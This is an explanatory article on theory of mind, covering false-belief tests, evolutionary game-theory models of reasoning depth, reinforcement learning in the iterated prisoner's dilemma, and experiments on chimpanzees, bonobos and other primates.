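# The evolution of theory of mind and its presence in reinforcement learning agents

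## The basic ideas of theory of mind, natural selection and reinforcement learning

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict or explain what others do. People rely on it all day, mostly without noticing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a woman searching her purse. An onlooker supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she believes it is in there, although neither the desire nor the belief is visible.

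Psychologists have tested apes and children for theory of mind since around 1980, and two other fields have since taken up the subject. Biologists and game theorists model how natural selection could have produced it and when it is advantageous. Computer scientists study whether artificial agents develop anything like it through reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards. In both fields, it matters whether individuals' interests align, because an individual who can work out what another believes and wants can use this knowledge to help or to deceive. Both fields also face the methodological problem that an individual can deal very successfully with others without attributing mental states to anyone.

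### Beliefs, false beliefs and nested beliefs

The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in an article on chimpanzees. They defined it as attributing mental states to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe these states directly and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. The definition does not require these inferences to be accurate, so someone who constantly misjudges other people still has a theory of mind, though a poor one.

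Beliefs are well suited to testing theory of mind because they can be wrong. An observer could predict that a hungry man will walk to a fridge with food in it by reasoning about his beliefs, or simply by knowing where the food is. Bloom and German (2000) explain that a false belief makes a stricter test, because to predict what someone will do based on it, the observer has to treat the person's mental state, rather than the world, as the cause of the action.

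The standard false-belief test is the Sally–Anne test, which Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues adapted in 1985 from Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner's 1983 task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. A child who answers from their own knowledge says the box. To answer correctly that Sally will look in the basket, the child has to distinguish where the marble is from where Sally thinks it is.

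Young children consistently answer such questions wrongly by naming the real location, then typically begin to answer consistently correctly in the preschool years. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports this pattern in communities around the world, with some variation in timing, and describes claims of false-belief understanding in infants as contentious. A failure is harder to interpret than a success. Bloom and German point out that the task is difficult even for a child who knows that beliefs can be false, because the child also has to follow what two characters do.

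Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. Suppose an ice-cream van has driven from the park to the church, and Mary, who didn't see it move, sets off to buy an ice cream. Someone using zero-order reasoning considers only where the van is, not what anyone believes, and expects Mary to go to the church. Someone using first-order reasoning considers Mary's belief that the van is still in the park, and expects her to go there. If John then goes looking for Mary, predicting where he will go takes second-order reasoning, because it depends on where John thinks Mary thinks the van is. Children manage second-order problems about two years after first-order ones, and Premack and Woodruff thought that about four nested steps were enough to make any human uncomfortable.

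In a review of research on nested mental states, Hayashi warns that researchers number the orders differently. The numbering above follows Perner and Wimmer. In *Game Theory of Mind*, Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) number each order one higher, so their "first-order" player ignores the other player's goals.

### How selection acts on strategies

Classical game theory assumes that each player is rational and allows for the other's rationality. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) describes the endless regress that follows, in which A thinks of B, who is thinking of A. In the 1970s, the biologist John Maynard Smith and his co-author George Price avoided this regress by replacing the reasoning players with a population in which each individual carries a strategy. They treated the payoff from the game as fitness, which determines how fast a type spreads. Strategies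 with higher payoffs become more common, whether or not their carriers understand anything. This is a convenient starting point for studying theory of mind, because a modeller can put types that reason about others into competition with types that do not, and see which spread.

The standing example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, at the same time, to cooperate or to defect. The usual payoffs to the player who chooses the row are these:

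| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting is the best response to either choice, since a player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Yet two players who both defect get only 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

What happens to a large population that plays this game? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets out the simplest rule. Let $p_C$ be the share of cooperators, $W_C$ their average fitness and $\overline{W}$ the average fitness of everyone. The share of cooperators in the next generation is then

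$$p_C' = p_C \, \frac{W_C}{\overline{W}}.$$

If half the population initially cooperates and individuals meet at random, a cooperator earns 3 half the time and 0 half the time, for an average of 1.5. A defector averages 3 (half of 5 plus half of 1). The population average is 2.25, so the new share of cooperators is 0.5 × 1.5 / 2.25, or one third. Another step reduces it to about 18 percent. If each individual also had a basic fitness of 10 from the rest of its life, the first step would only reduce the share from 50 to 47 percent, but cooperation would still decline towards zero.

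When the steps are small, the rule turns into the replicator dynamics, in which the share $x_i$ of type $i$ changes at the rate

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(\pi_i - \langle \pi \rangle),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the fitness of the type and $\langle \pi \rangle$ the population average. A type above the average grows and a type below it shrinks. The same equation has a reading without any births or deaths. If people compare their payoff with that of a randomly chosen other person, and copy a more successful one with a probability proportional to the difference, the strategies in the population follow the replicator dynamics too. A model of this sort can therefore describe the spread of a habit as well as the spread of a gene. It has one blind spot, in that it cannot bring in a strategy that nobody yet uses.

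Repetition changes the prospects of cooperation. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet for many rounds. This makes it a mixed-motive interaction, because both want to avoid mutual defection but would still like to exploit the other. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod recalls on the University of Michigan's *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site* that tit-for-tat was the simplest entry in his first computer tournament and won, and that it won again against a larger field of 62 entries.

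Tit-for-tat's reputation has since declined. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) ran 195 strategies through more than 45,000 tournaments with randomly chosen participants. Tit-for-tat did best in standard tournaments without errors, but even there it typically finished about a third of the way down the ranking. Errors hurt it because it retaliates immediately, so a single error can lock two tit-for-tat players into a long exchange of retaliation. It remains a useful example because its rule is so transparent. An observer might well describe it as forgiving or vengeful, although it only copies the other player's last move.

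Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat and a strategy that always defects earn the following against each other:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 |

Now the outcome depends on the starting point. If 5 percent of the population play tit-for-tat, they average 10.05 while the defectors average 10.2, so tit-for-tat dies out. At 10 percent, they average 11.1 while the defectors average 10.4, so tit-for-tat takes over. The threshold is one in seventeen. The replicator dynamics can therefore explain why reciprocity persists once it is moderately common, but not how it began, since a lone tit-for-tat player in a huge population always starts below the threshold.

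Real populations are finite, so a new type can take over by chance. The Moran process is the standard model of this. At each step, one individual reproduces, chosen by a random draw that Traulsen and Hauert compare to a roulette wheel on which fitter individuals occupy larger fields. Its single offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population, so the population size stays constant. Eventually, one type replaces all others. If all types are equally fit, a single newcomer among $N$ individuals has a $1/N$ chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole population. Selection favours the newcomer's takeover when its chance is greater than $1/N$.

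By that measure, a single tit-for-tat player can do well among defectors. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, by Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, proves that when the game contributes only a little to fitness and the population is large, selection favours the replacement of defectors by tit-for-tat if the dividing line in the replicator dynamics lies below one third. With the payoffs above, this requires more than 3 rounds per encounter on average. Very small groups need more, over 6.75 rounds with four individuals and over 10.5 with three, because helping a co-player in such a small group also strengthens a competitor.

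### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning changes a single agent. At each step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that links what it has observed to what it does next, and is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

Immediate reward is a poor guide to long-term reward, so many methods also estimate value, which is the reward the agent can expect from the present state onwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before it. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation is then worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 30. Steady defection brings 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a value of 14. An agent can learn such values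 without computing these sums, because the value of a state equals the next reward plus 0.9 times the value of the state that follows. If the agent's current estimate for mutual cooperation is 20, one more cooperative round gives it 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, and it raises the estimate slightly. Over many such rounds the estimate settles at 30, the only number equal to 3 plus 0.9 times itself.

The best policy against a co-player who always defects is the opposite one. The agent can tell which kind of co-player it faces only from the moves so far. This is a case of partial observability, in which an agent sees only part of the state of its world. The hidden part may also be physical. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet et al., 2018) uses small grid worlds in which agents look for objects and may see only their near surroundings. If someone moves an object while such an agent is looking elsewhere,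 the agent may go to the object's old location, as Sally does.

Learning is harder still when the co-player is also learning. Suppose an agent has found that cooperation is worth 30 and has come to cooperate whatever happens. Its co-player then learns that defection now gives it a reward of 5 every round. As soon as the co-player starts defecting, the first agent's cooperation is worth 0, and its estimate of 30 is wrong even though the rules of the game have not changed. Yoshida and colleagues point out that the value of a state to one player depends on how the other behaves, and therefore on the state's value to the other. An agent that could infer how its co-player's policy was going to change would have an advantage over one that only averaged past rewards.

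### Selection and learning compared

Natural selection changes which types make up a population over generations, while learning changes what one individual does within its lifetime. In the simplest models of selection, each individual keeps one strategy for life. Selection and learning can work together when individuals inherit a way of learning instead of a finished strategy, and the rewards they get from what they learn then count towards their fitness.

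A small calculation shows how this could be advantageous. Suppose half of the co-players cooperate unconditionally and half play tit-for-tat, with ten rounds per encounter. Against them, tit-for-tat averages 30 points and constant defection 32. Now add a simple learner that defects in the first round and cooperates in the second. If the co-player also cooperates in the second round, the learner defects from then on; otherwise it keeps cooperating. It earns 48 points against unconditional cooperators and 29 against tit-for-tat, an average of 38.5, so selection favours it while it is rare. When two such learners meet, however, each mistakes the other for an unconditional cooperator, and both earn only 12. Whether selection favours the learner therefore depends on which other strategies are present, and the same will hold for reasoning about minds.

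The distinction between natural selection and reinforcement learning is also less clear when engineers use selection to train artificial agents. Evolutionary algorithms set the parameters of many of the top strategies in Glynatsi and Knight's standard tournaments, including small neural networks and lookup tables. These algorithms copy and vary the better performers over many simulated generations.

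### What counts as evidence

Researchers can look for theory of mind in an animal or a program by examining how it acts, what it predicts others will do, or what it represents internally.

Behaviour is the easiest evidence of theory of mind to observe but also the easiest to misread, because a behaviour rule, a learned link from visible cues to a good response, can produce the same actions. In the Sally–Anne test, the rule "people look for a thing where they last put it" gives the right answer without reference to belief. An experimenter can expose this rule by letting Sally watch through a window as Anne moves the marble to the box, since Sally will then look in the box and not where she put the marble. The rule "people look where they last saw the thing" also handles this case, and fails only if, say, somebody tells Sally about the move by telephone. A learner with enough varied practice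 could learn a rule for every variation. Premack and Woodruff accepted that associations of this kind guide expectations in familiar situations, but argued that in new ones the expectations come from something more like a theory. The strongest behavioural evidence therefore comes from situations unlike any in the subject's past. Even there, the two explanations need not exclude each other. Call (2001) proposed that chimpanzees learn social cues and can also abstract knowledge from them to solve novel problems.

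A player's motives can also produce behaviour that looks like theory of mind. Yoshida and colleagues studied the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a less valuable rabbit alone. In their model, players who reason about each other to several orders settle on hunting the stag. Players who infer nothing about each other behave the same way if their own payoffs already reward outcomes that are good for both, so an observer could not distinguish the two kinds of player from their hunting alone.

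Predictions test theory of mind more directly than actions in a game do. A subject may understand a co-player but play badly because it lacks the skill or incentive to use that knowledge, whereas asking it to predict the co-player's next move tests the knowledge alone. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network solely to make such predictions. They argue that people also understand one another through models that are useful for prediction and planning, however little these resemble what happens in the brain. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that a machine should also be able to explain why someone acts, which software that only extrapolates a pedestrian's path cannot do. This requirement matters in practice because predictions, like actions, can rely on surface cues, and a system that relies on them will fail when the cues change.

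Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network and check whether the network's activity carries information about where a co-player believes an object to be, separately from where the object is. Finding such information does not prove that the agent represents the belief and uses it. The network may store only the cues, such as who was in the room when the object moved, from which the researchers' own analysis then computes the belief. It may also contain the information but not use it. A more telling experiment is to alter the activity so that it corresponds to a different belief and see whether the agent treats its co-player accordingly.

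## What animals understand about each other, and why the ability may have evolved

For about two decades after Premack and Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, laboratory experiments mostly suggested that they do not. In one experiment from the 1990s, chimpanzees could beg for food from either of two people. When one person faced them and the other had turned her back, they begged from the one facing them, but when one person had a bucket over his head, they begged from either indiscriminately. Observations in more natural settings suggested that chimpanzees do have a theory of mind. Jane Goodall described a chimpanzee that spotted fruit in a tree but didn't take it or look at it until the others had left.

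Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, suspected that the experiments were at fault, since most of them required a chimpanzee and a human to communicate about food. Chimpanzees normally compete for food that one animal can keep for itself, and most probably never meet anyone who points it out to them. The psychologists therefore had chimpanzees compete with each other.

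### Chimpanzees competing for food

The basic setup comes from *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (Hare, Call and colleagues, 2000). Two chimpanzees wait in rooms on opposite sides of a middle room. One is dominant, which here means only that it usually wins contests over food. An experimenter puts two pieces of fruit in the middle room, one in the open and one behind a small barrier, where only the other chimpanzee, the subordinate, can see it. Dominants take all the food they can see, so a subordinate that knows what its rival can see should go for the piece behind the barrier.

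Subordinates did get the hidden piece much more often than the visible one. They might have been avoiding whichever piece the dominant was walking towards, so the experimenters gave them a small head start, which forced them to choose first. In another test, when a transparent barrier replaced the opaque one, subordinates no longer preferred the food behind it. Call stresses that these chimpanzees had never encountered a transparent barrier in a contest before.

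The 2001 experiments asked whether subordinates also keep track of what a rival has seen in the past. The experimenters now used two cloth bags as barriers and placed a single piece of fruit behind one of them, always on the subordinate's side. The subordinate watched everything. What the dominant saw varied:

| Condition | What the dominant saw |
|---|---|
| **Uninformed** | Nothing, because its door stayed closed |
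| **Control for uninformed** | The hiding of the fruit |
| **Misinformed** | The hiding, but not the fruit's later move to the other bag |
| **Control for misinformed** | Both the hiding and the move |

The subordinate saw the same scene in every condition when it had to choose, with fruit behind one bag and a closed door across the room. Nine subordinates were tested in 33 pairings, and each pairing had four trials per condition. In both comparisons, eight of the nine got more food when the dominant did not know where the fruit was, and the other got the same amount in both conditions. When the dominant did know, most subordinates sometimes stayed in their own cage for the full 30 seconds, staring at the closed door.

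Subordinates do not seem to have avoided the fruit only because a dominant that watches the hiding looks threatening. That could explain the uninformed condition, but in the misinformed condition the dominant also watched the hiding, and subordinates still went for the fruit more often than in the control. They also did not seem to be learning during the experiment, since their results did not change detectably over four sessions.

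In a further experiment, a dominant watched food being hidden, and the experimenters then waited 90 seconds. On half the trials, they replaced the dominant during the wait with another that had not seen the hiding. Seven of the eight subordinates got more food against the newcomer, and the eighth got the same amount in both conditions. The hiding procedure was the same in both conditions, so the subordinates must have kept track of which individual had watched it.

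The results were less clear when subordinates had to choose between two hidden pieces of food, only one of which the dominant had seen being hidden, and they showed no reliable preference. Hare and colleagues attribute this to a new tactic. Eight of the dominants had started following the subordinate to whichever bag it approached, so it no longer mattered what they had seen. This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the result, and they also acknowledge that keeping track of two objects may be too difficult for a chimpanzee.

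Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, repeated the earlier experiments with seven other chimpanzees. Subordinates again ended up with more hidden than visible food, but this could happen simply because the dominant took the visible piece. The piece a subordinate reaches for first is more informative, and subordinates showed no preference for reaching for the hidden one first. In the main test, subordinates favoured the hidden piece in four pairs, the visible piece in eight and neither in seven. In later tests, even the animals that tended to approach the hidden food first did not distinguish between barriers that blocked the rival's view and those that did not.

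The replication used a smaller room and placed the food closer together, which may have mattered. *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation* (Braeuer, Call and Tomasello) found the original preference again, but only with some arrangements of the competition space. The effect therefore seems real but fragile. It also does not show that chimpanzees understand false beliefs, because a subordinate that avoids food its rival knows about will do equally well whether the rival is ignorant of the food or mistaken about it. Researchers have since adapted this contest for artificial agents, where the same limit applies.

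### Where apes expect a mistaken person to go

Apes did badly in early tests of false belief, in which they had to choose food on the basis of somebody else's mistake. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees know what others know but not what others believe. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) instead used an infrared eye-tracker to measure where chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans looked while watching short films.

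In one film shown to apes, a man watches somebody in a King Kong suit hide in one of two haystacks. Kong then moves to the other haystack, either while the man is watching or while he is away. In both versions, Kong leaves altogether before the man comes back to search. The man should believe that Kong is in the second haystack if he saw the move, and in the first if he missed it. The film ends as he approaches midway between the two, and the test is which haystack the ape looks at first. The ape cannot get the right answer from knowing where Kong is, because Kong has gone, and a habit of looking at the first or last hiding place would give the wrong answer in one of the versions.

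In the first film, 30 of 40 apes looked at one of the haystacks as the man approached, and 20 of those 30 looked first at the one where he believed Kong was. That could easily be chance (P = 0.098). In a second film, about a stolen stone in one of two boxes, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the correct box (P = 0.016). The combined result for the 29 apes that saw both films was clearly significant.

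The main reason for caution is that the method has proved unreliable in humans. The design follows a 2007 study by Victoria Southgate and colleagues, in which two-year-olds seemed to anticipate where a mistaken person would search. In 2021, Dora Kampis and colleagues, including two of the original authors, repeated that study with 160 children and did not find the effect. Even when the person had no false belief, only about half of the children looked to the correct place. Because the method failed to get the children to predict anything, their failure is little evidence about whether two-year-olds understand beliefs, but it makes a positive result from the same method harder to trust. Other infant studies rely on infants' tendency to look longer at events that contradict their expectations (see *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*), and attempts to repeat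 these have also had mixed results.

*Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* provides a different kind of evidence, from apes given the opportunity to help a person. David Buttelmann and colleagues report that the apes, as a group, helped differently depending on whether the person's belief was true or false.

### The behaviour-rule objection

Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2007 that no experiment of this general type could demonstrate theory of mind in an animal. They reasoned that an ape that attributes knowledge to a rival must rely on something it can observe, such as the rival facing the food while somebody hid it. But if the ape can learn that a rival who faced the food knows where it is, and that a rival who knows where it is will take it, the ape could also learn directly that a rival who faced the food will take it, so its behavior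 can be explained without assuming that it attributes knowledge to the rival.

This objection applies to more of the evidence than one might expect. A subordinate would succeed in the uninformed and misinformed conditions if it followed this rule: "a rival goes to food if it was facing the place where the food was last put." If it applied the rule to each rival separately, it would also succeed when the experimenters swapped the dominants. Krupenye and colleagues concede that an animal could in principle pass any test in which an object changes place by using the rule familiar from the Sally–Anne test, that people look for a thing where they last saw it.

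One reply is that behaviour rules become unwieldy. Suppose five different cues can show that a rival knows about food, and a subordinate can respond in four ways. Linking every cue to every response takes twenty rules, whereas linking all five cues to one internal state, and that state to the four responses, takes nine. Call describes this argument, which comes from Andrew Whiten. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, add that critics tend to propose a new rule for each new result, and can rarely show that the animals had the experiences needed to learn it. These are good reasons to doubt the critics' account, but they do not rule it out, because natural selection could have built in rules that the animals never had to learn.

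An experiment in which the two accounts predict different behaviour would be a better reply. The usual proposal is the goggles experiment, in which the subject first tries on two blindfolds that look alike from the outside, one opaque and one see-through. It then watches somebody else wearing one of them. The subject has never seen how others behave in these blindfolds, so it cannot have learned a rule about that and can only draw on its own experience of seeing or not seeing. Human infants pass a similar test. They follow a blindfolded adult's gaze less if their own blindfold was opaque.

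Karg (2015) adapted the idea for chimpanzees. Each chimpanzee first learned that it could see through one of the objects, though they all looked opaque from where it was during the test. The chimpanzees did not use this experience when following a person's gaze, but did use it when competing with a person for food. *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) then combined the goggles test with a film about a false belief. Some apes first learned that a barrier was opaque, and others learned that they could see through it at close range. All of them then watched the same film, in which a man stood behind such a barrier while somebody moved an object. Only the apes that had learned the barrier was opaque expected him to search where the object had been.

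This is the best evidence so far against the explanation that apes rely on behaviour rules. A critic can still propose a rule that the ape learned from its own behaviour, such as "whoever is behind this barrier does not react to what happens on the other side". But to use such a rule, the ape must apply its own experience to somebody else, which is close to perspective taking. The evidence also still relies on anticipatory looking, which has the problems described above.

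### Bonobos pointing for an ignorant partner

Most of these experiments involve competition or only watching. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested whether apes use what they know about a partner's knowledge in order to cooperate. A bonobo watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups. The partner, a second person, sat opposite behind a barrier that was either opaque or had a window. The barrier was then removed, and the partner waited ten seconds, wondering aloud where the food was. The bonobo got the food if the partner found it.

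Three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, each completed 24 trials with an ignorant partner and 24 with a knowledgeable one. They pointed more often and faster when the partner was ignorant; the odds of pointing were about 0.29 times as high with a knowledgeable partner. When they pointed, they usually chose the right cup, so they tracked both where the food was and whether the partner had seen it. In a control test, Nyota pointed less when nobody was there, which suggests he was communicating and not just reaching. The small sample is a weakness. Catherine Crockford, who studies wild chimpanzees, called the study valuable in an interview with Michigan Public (2025), but credited the effect to "at least two of three bonobos".

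Two published letters question what the bonobos understood. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, points out that they had practised with a partner who saw where the food was hidden and always produced it, so they had learned that pointing was unnecessary with such a partner. When the partner was ignorant, a bonobo that did not point got the food only about a third of the time, because the partner had to guess among three cups. Rewards alone could therefore teach the animal when to point. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning during the test, but this does not rule out earlier learning. Tauzin also reports that apes did not adapt their pointing to a partner's ignorance in a task they had not practised.

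*Informing does not require attributing ignorance* (Royka and Santos, 2025) raises the subtler objection that a bonobo may point out food without representing its partner's ignorance. It may only recognise when the partner knows where the food is, and point in all other cases just to be safe. Similarly, a prisoner who sees a stranger pass the window may bang on the glass and point to the key without having any idea what the stranger knows. Royka and Santos suggest testing whether bonobos expect an ignorant partner to look for information, or are surprised if that partner finds food on the first try among fifty hiding places. In their *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye agree that their experiment alone cannot rule out that bonobos represent knowledge but not ignorance.

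### Seven species against programmed opponents

Experiments that allow only success or failure make it difficult to compare species. Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017), in *Reading wild minds*, instead examined how animals learn over many rounds of a game. They tested 39 animals from seven species, including lemurs, macaques, mangabeys, gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees. In each round, a familiar keeper hid a piece of fruit in one hand and the animal picked a hand. A computer program told the keeper which hand to use. Each session lasted 60 rounds and used one of three programs:

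- A biased program put the fruit in the same hand 65 percent of the time, whatever the animal did.
- A zero-order program tracked how often the animal chose each hand and hid the fruit in the hand it expected the animal not to pick.
- A first-order program assumed that the animal was itself trying to predict the keeper, estimated what the animal expected, and hid the fruit accordingly.

On average, the animals beat the biased program and lost about equally to the two adaptive ones. Human adults in an earlier experiment beat both adaptive programs. The most obvious explanation is that the animals do not reason about their opponent at all, but the scores could also mean that they reason about the keeper's intentions from a false assumption. An animal that believed the keeper wanted to feed it would keep choosing the same hand so that the keeper could learn where to put the fruit, and both adaptive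 programs would exploit this.

To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers fitted models of different learning styles to each animal's sequence of choices. The probability that a species' choices matched a style involving some theory of mind depended mainly on its brain volume and very little on the size of its social groups. Even the most sophisticated style they found was only a precursor of human theory of mind. Species with larger brains scored worse in the game, perhaps because they were more inclined to treat the keeper as a partner.

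Brain volume and group size are usually correlated in primates (0.62 across 130 species), which makes their effects hard to separate. They were not correlated among the seven species in this experiment, so their effects could be compared. But seven species provide only seven values of brain volume, however many animals take part, and one unusual species could change the result. The experiment's result also fits poorly with a different set of tests in *The lemur baseline*, where lemurs, despite their small brains, did as well as monkeys on a theory of mind scale and better than apes.

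### Rival explanations of its origin

The oldest explanation is that theory of mind evolved to outwit others. According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, complex groups favour individuals that can deceive and detect deception, and as some get better at this, the others benefit more from improving too. The social brain hypothesis holds that the demands of group life drove the growth of primate brains, which use a lot of energy. The correlation between group size and brain volume supports both hypotheses. So do field reports of apes hiding food or a fearful expression from rivals, and the success of chimpanzees in contests over food. But the correlation could also arise if brains grew because food was scattered and hard to find, and larger brains then allowed larger groups. Devaine and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which theory of mind builds on general intelligence.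 This explains which species could develop the ability, but not how it benefited them.

Michael Tomasello and others argue that what is special about human theory of mind originated in cooperation. People form shared goals, and a partner who knows what the other has and has not noticed can point things out, teach and divide the work. In support of this, chimpanzees often fail to find food when a person points to it, while human children readily use such help. Dogs also follow pointing better than chimpanzees do, which Hare and colleagues attribute to dogs' different selection pressures and rearing. However, apes are better at cooperating than the hypothesis once implied. In *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions*, Grueneisen and colleagues found that apes showed or concealed their choices depending on whether they were playing with a partner or a competitor,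 and did particularly well with the partner. The hypothesis also presupposes a good deal of cooperation, so its supporters need to explain why selection did not favour those who exploited it.

The logician Rineke Verbrugge proposed in 2009 that mixed-motive interactions, such as negotiations, favoured reasoning about what others think about one's own thoughts. A negotiator has to find out what the other side wants in order to reach any agreement, while hiding how much they themselves would concede. *Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar pressure on early humans, who had to recognise which members of their group would cooperate and which would defect. The difficulties of the larger-brained primates in the hiding game show how much an animal can lose by misjudging this. But nearly every real interaction has mixed motives, so the hypothesis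 is compatible with almost any observation of animals and therefore hard to test on them.

Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith gave a different explanation in 2014. They compared explicit mind reading, the deliberate kind that people can put into words, with reading print. Children learn to read print from adults, using abilities that evolved for other purposes, and Heyes and Frith argue that they learn to reason about minds in much the same way. Some of their evidence comes from Nicaragua, where deaf people created a new sign language within a few decades. Adults who had grown up with an early form of it, which had few signs for mental states, did worse on false-belief tests than younger signers with a richer vocabulary. This shows that language and teaching matter for human performance, though not that they are the whole explanation. If apes do anticipate what a mistaken person will do, they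 do so without such teaching. Heyes and Frith accept that simpler, implicit abilities may exist, but their hypothesis does not specify their origin.

Nobody can check these explanations directly against the past. A fossil skull shows roughly how large a brain was, but not what the animal understood about its companions. Comparing living species can suggest when the ability evolved. If humans and other apes both anticipate mistaken actions, their last common ancestor probably did too. But the comparison does not show what the ability was good for at the time, and the full human version evolved only once, so there is no second case to compare it with. As Lenaerts and colleagues note, researchers who lack historical data can turn to evolutionary models. To build one, they have to specify things that the verbal hypotheses leave vague, such as how much effort reasoning takes, how often it goes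 wrong and how far the players' interests align. Such a model can show that a proposed evolutionary route would not have worked even under its own assumptions, but not which of the workable routes our ancestors took.

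## How many steps of reasoning about others selection favours

Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, reports that in experiments most people playing an unfamiliar game reason only one or two nested steps about the other players, and very few reason three or more. But if individuals inherit a limit on how many steps they can reason, and those who earn more in games against others leave more offspring, one might expect selection to keep raising the limit, because a player who thinks one step further than everyone else can outwit them.

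The limit may well be due in part to the energy that thinking takes. The brain accounts for about two percent of a person's weight but about twenty percent of the energy the body uses at rest. However, nobody knows how much energy one more step of reasoning takes, so a modeller who includes it can produce almost any limit by choosing the right number. Several modellers have therefore left it out, and found that in many games selection still would not favour ever deeper reasoning.

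### When a habit does as well as reasoning

The economist Dale Stahl developed one of the earliest of these models in *Evolution of Smart-n Players* (1991, published in a journal in 1993). He imagined a large population of "dumb" and "smart" players. Each dumb player always uses the same strategy. A smart player of level 1 knows how common each kind of dumb player is, and uses only strategies that could be a best response given that knowledge. It assumes nothing about the other smart players. A smart player of level 2 also knows how many level-1 players there are and what they do, and so on for higher levels. If several strategies remain, an inherited preference decides between them. The types then spread or decline much as in the replicator dynamics.

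Stahl found that evolution could not justify game theory's usual assumption that all players are extremely intelligent, because players who simply use the right strategy can do as well as smart ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, every smart player works out that defection is the best response and defects. Dumb players who always cooperate die out, but those who always defect earn exactly as much as the smart players and survive alongside them.

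The result also holds in games where reasoning leaves more than one sensible strategy, as long as the population eventually settles down. If smartness has a highest level, dumb players can never disappear for good. At each level, some players end up choosing the same way as some players one level below, so if the dumb players dwindled to nothing, every smart level would too. And if thinking reduces a player's payoff by an amount that rises with the level until it exceeds anything the player could win, the levels above a certain point die out.

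One objection is that Stahl's players face the same game forever, and a player who always defects would do badly in a game where the best choice is to match the other player. Stahl replied that a fair comparison should also allow dumb players a separate habit for each game. With two strategies and ten games there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible sets of habits, and selection could find the best of them. This reply resembles the behaviour-rule objection to the experiments with apes and has a similar weakness, because selection can only find good habits for games that keep coming back. Stahl thought dumb players might cope even with unfamiliar games by sorting them into a few kinds, but conceded that endless variety could drive these players out. Studying the advantage of reasoning in new situations requires separate models.

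### Games that reward another step, and games that do not

Mohlin let the same individuals play different games, and found that the number of steps selection favours depends heavily on which games they play. The published version, Mohlin (2012), *Evolution of theories of mind*, uses the level-k model, which economists developed to explain how people play games for the first time. A level-0 player chooses at random. Each higher-level player assumes that everyone else is exactly one level lower, and makes the best response to them. The 2009 draft mostly uses a similar model, in which players expect a mixture of all lower levels, but nearly all its results also hold in the level-k model.

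A level-1 player expects the other player to act randomly, so it attributes no beliefs or plans to them and does not need theory of mind. Players begin attributing a plan to the other player at level 2.

In a coordination game such as the stag hunt, a player does best by matching their partner's choice. Suppose hunting the stag is the best response to a level-0 partner, who chooses at random. Level-1 players then hunt the stag, level-2 players do the same because they expect their partner to, and so do players at every higher level. These players all earn the same, and they earn more than level-0 players, who die out. Selection therefore favours one step of reasoning over none, but does not favour any further steps.

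In the hawk–dove game, two animals compete for food and each can fight (hawk) or give way (dove). Selection in this game keeps more than one level of reasoning in the population. Suppose two hawks injure each other and get −2 each, a hawk gets 2 from meeting a dove, which gets 0, and two doves get 1 each. Against random play a hawk averages 0 and a dove 0.5, so level-1 players play dove. Level-2 players expect doves and play hawk. While level-2 players are rare, they do better than level-1 players, because they mostly meet doves and get 2, whereas doves get only 1 from each other. If nearly everyone were at level 2, a level-1 player would do better, getting 0 by giving way while the hawks injured each other. With only these two levels, the population settles with a third of its members at level 2, where both levels average two thirds of a point. Level-3 players would play dove, just as level-1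 players do. Mohlin proves that in two-strategy games of this kind, no population made up of a single level is stable.

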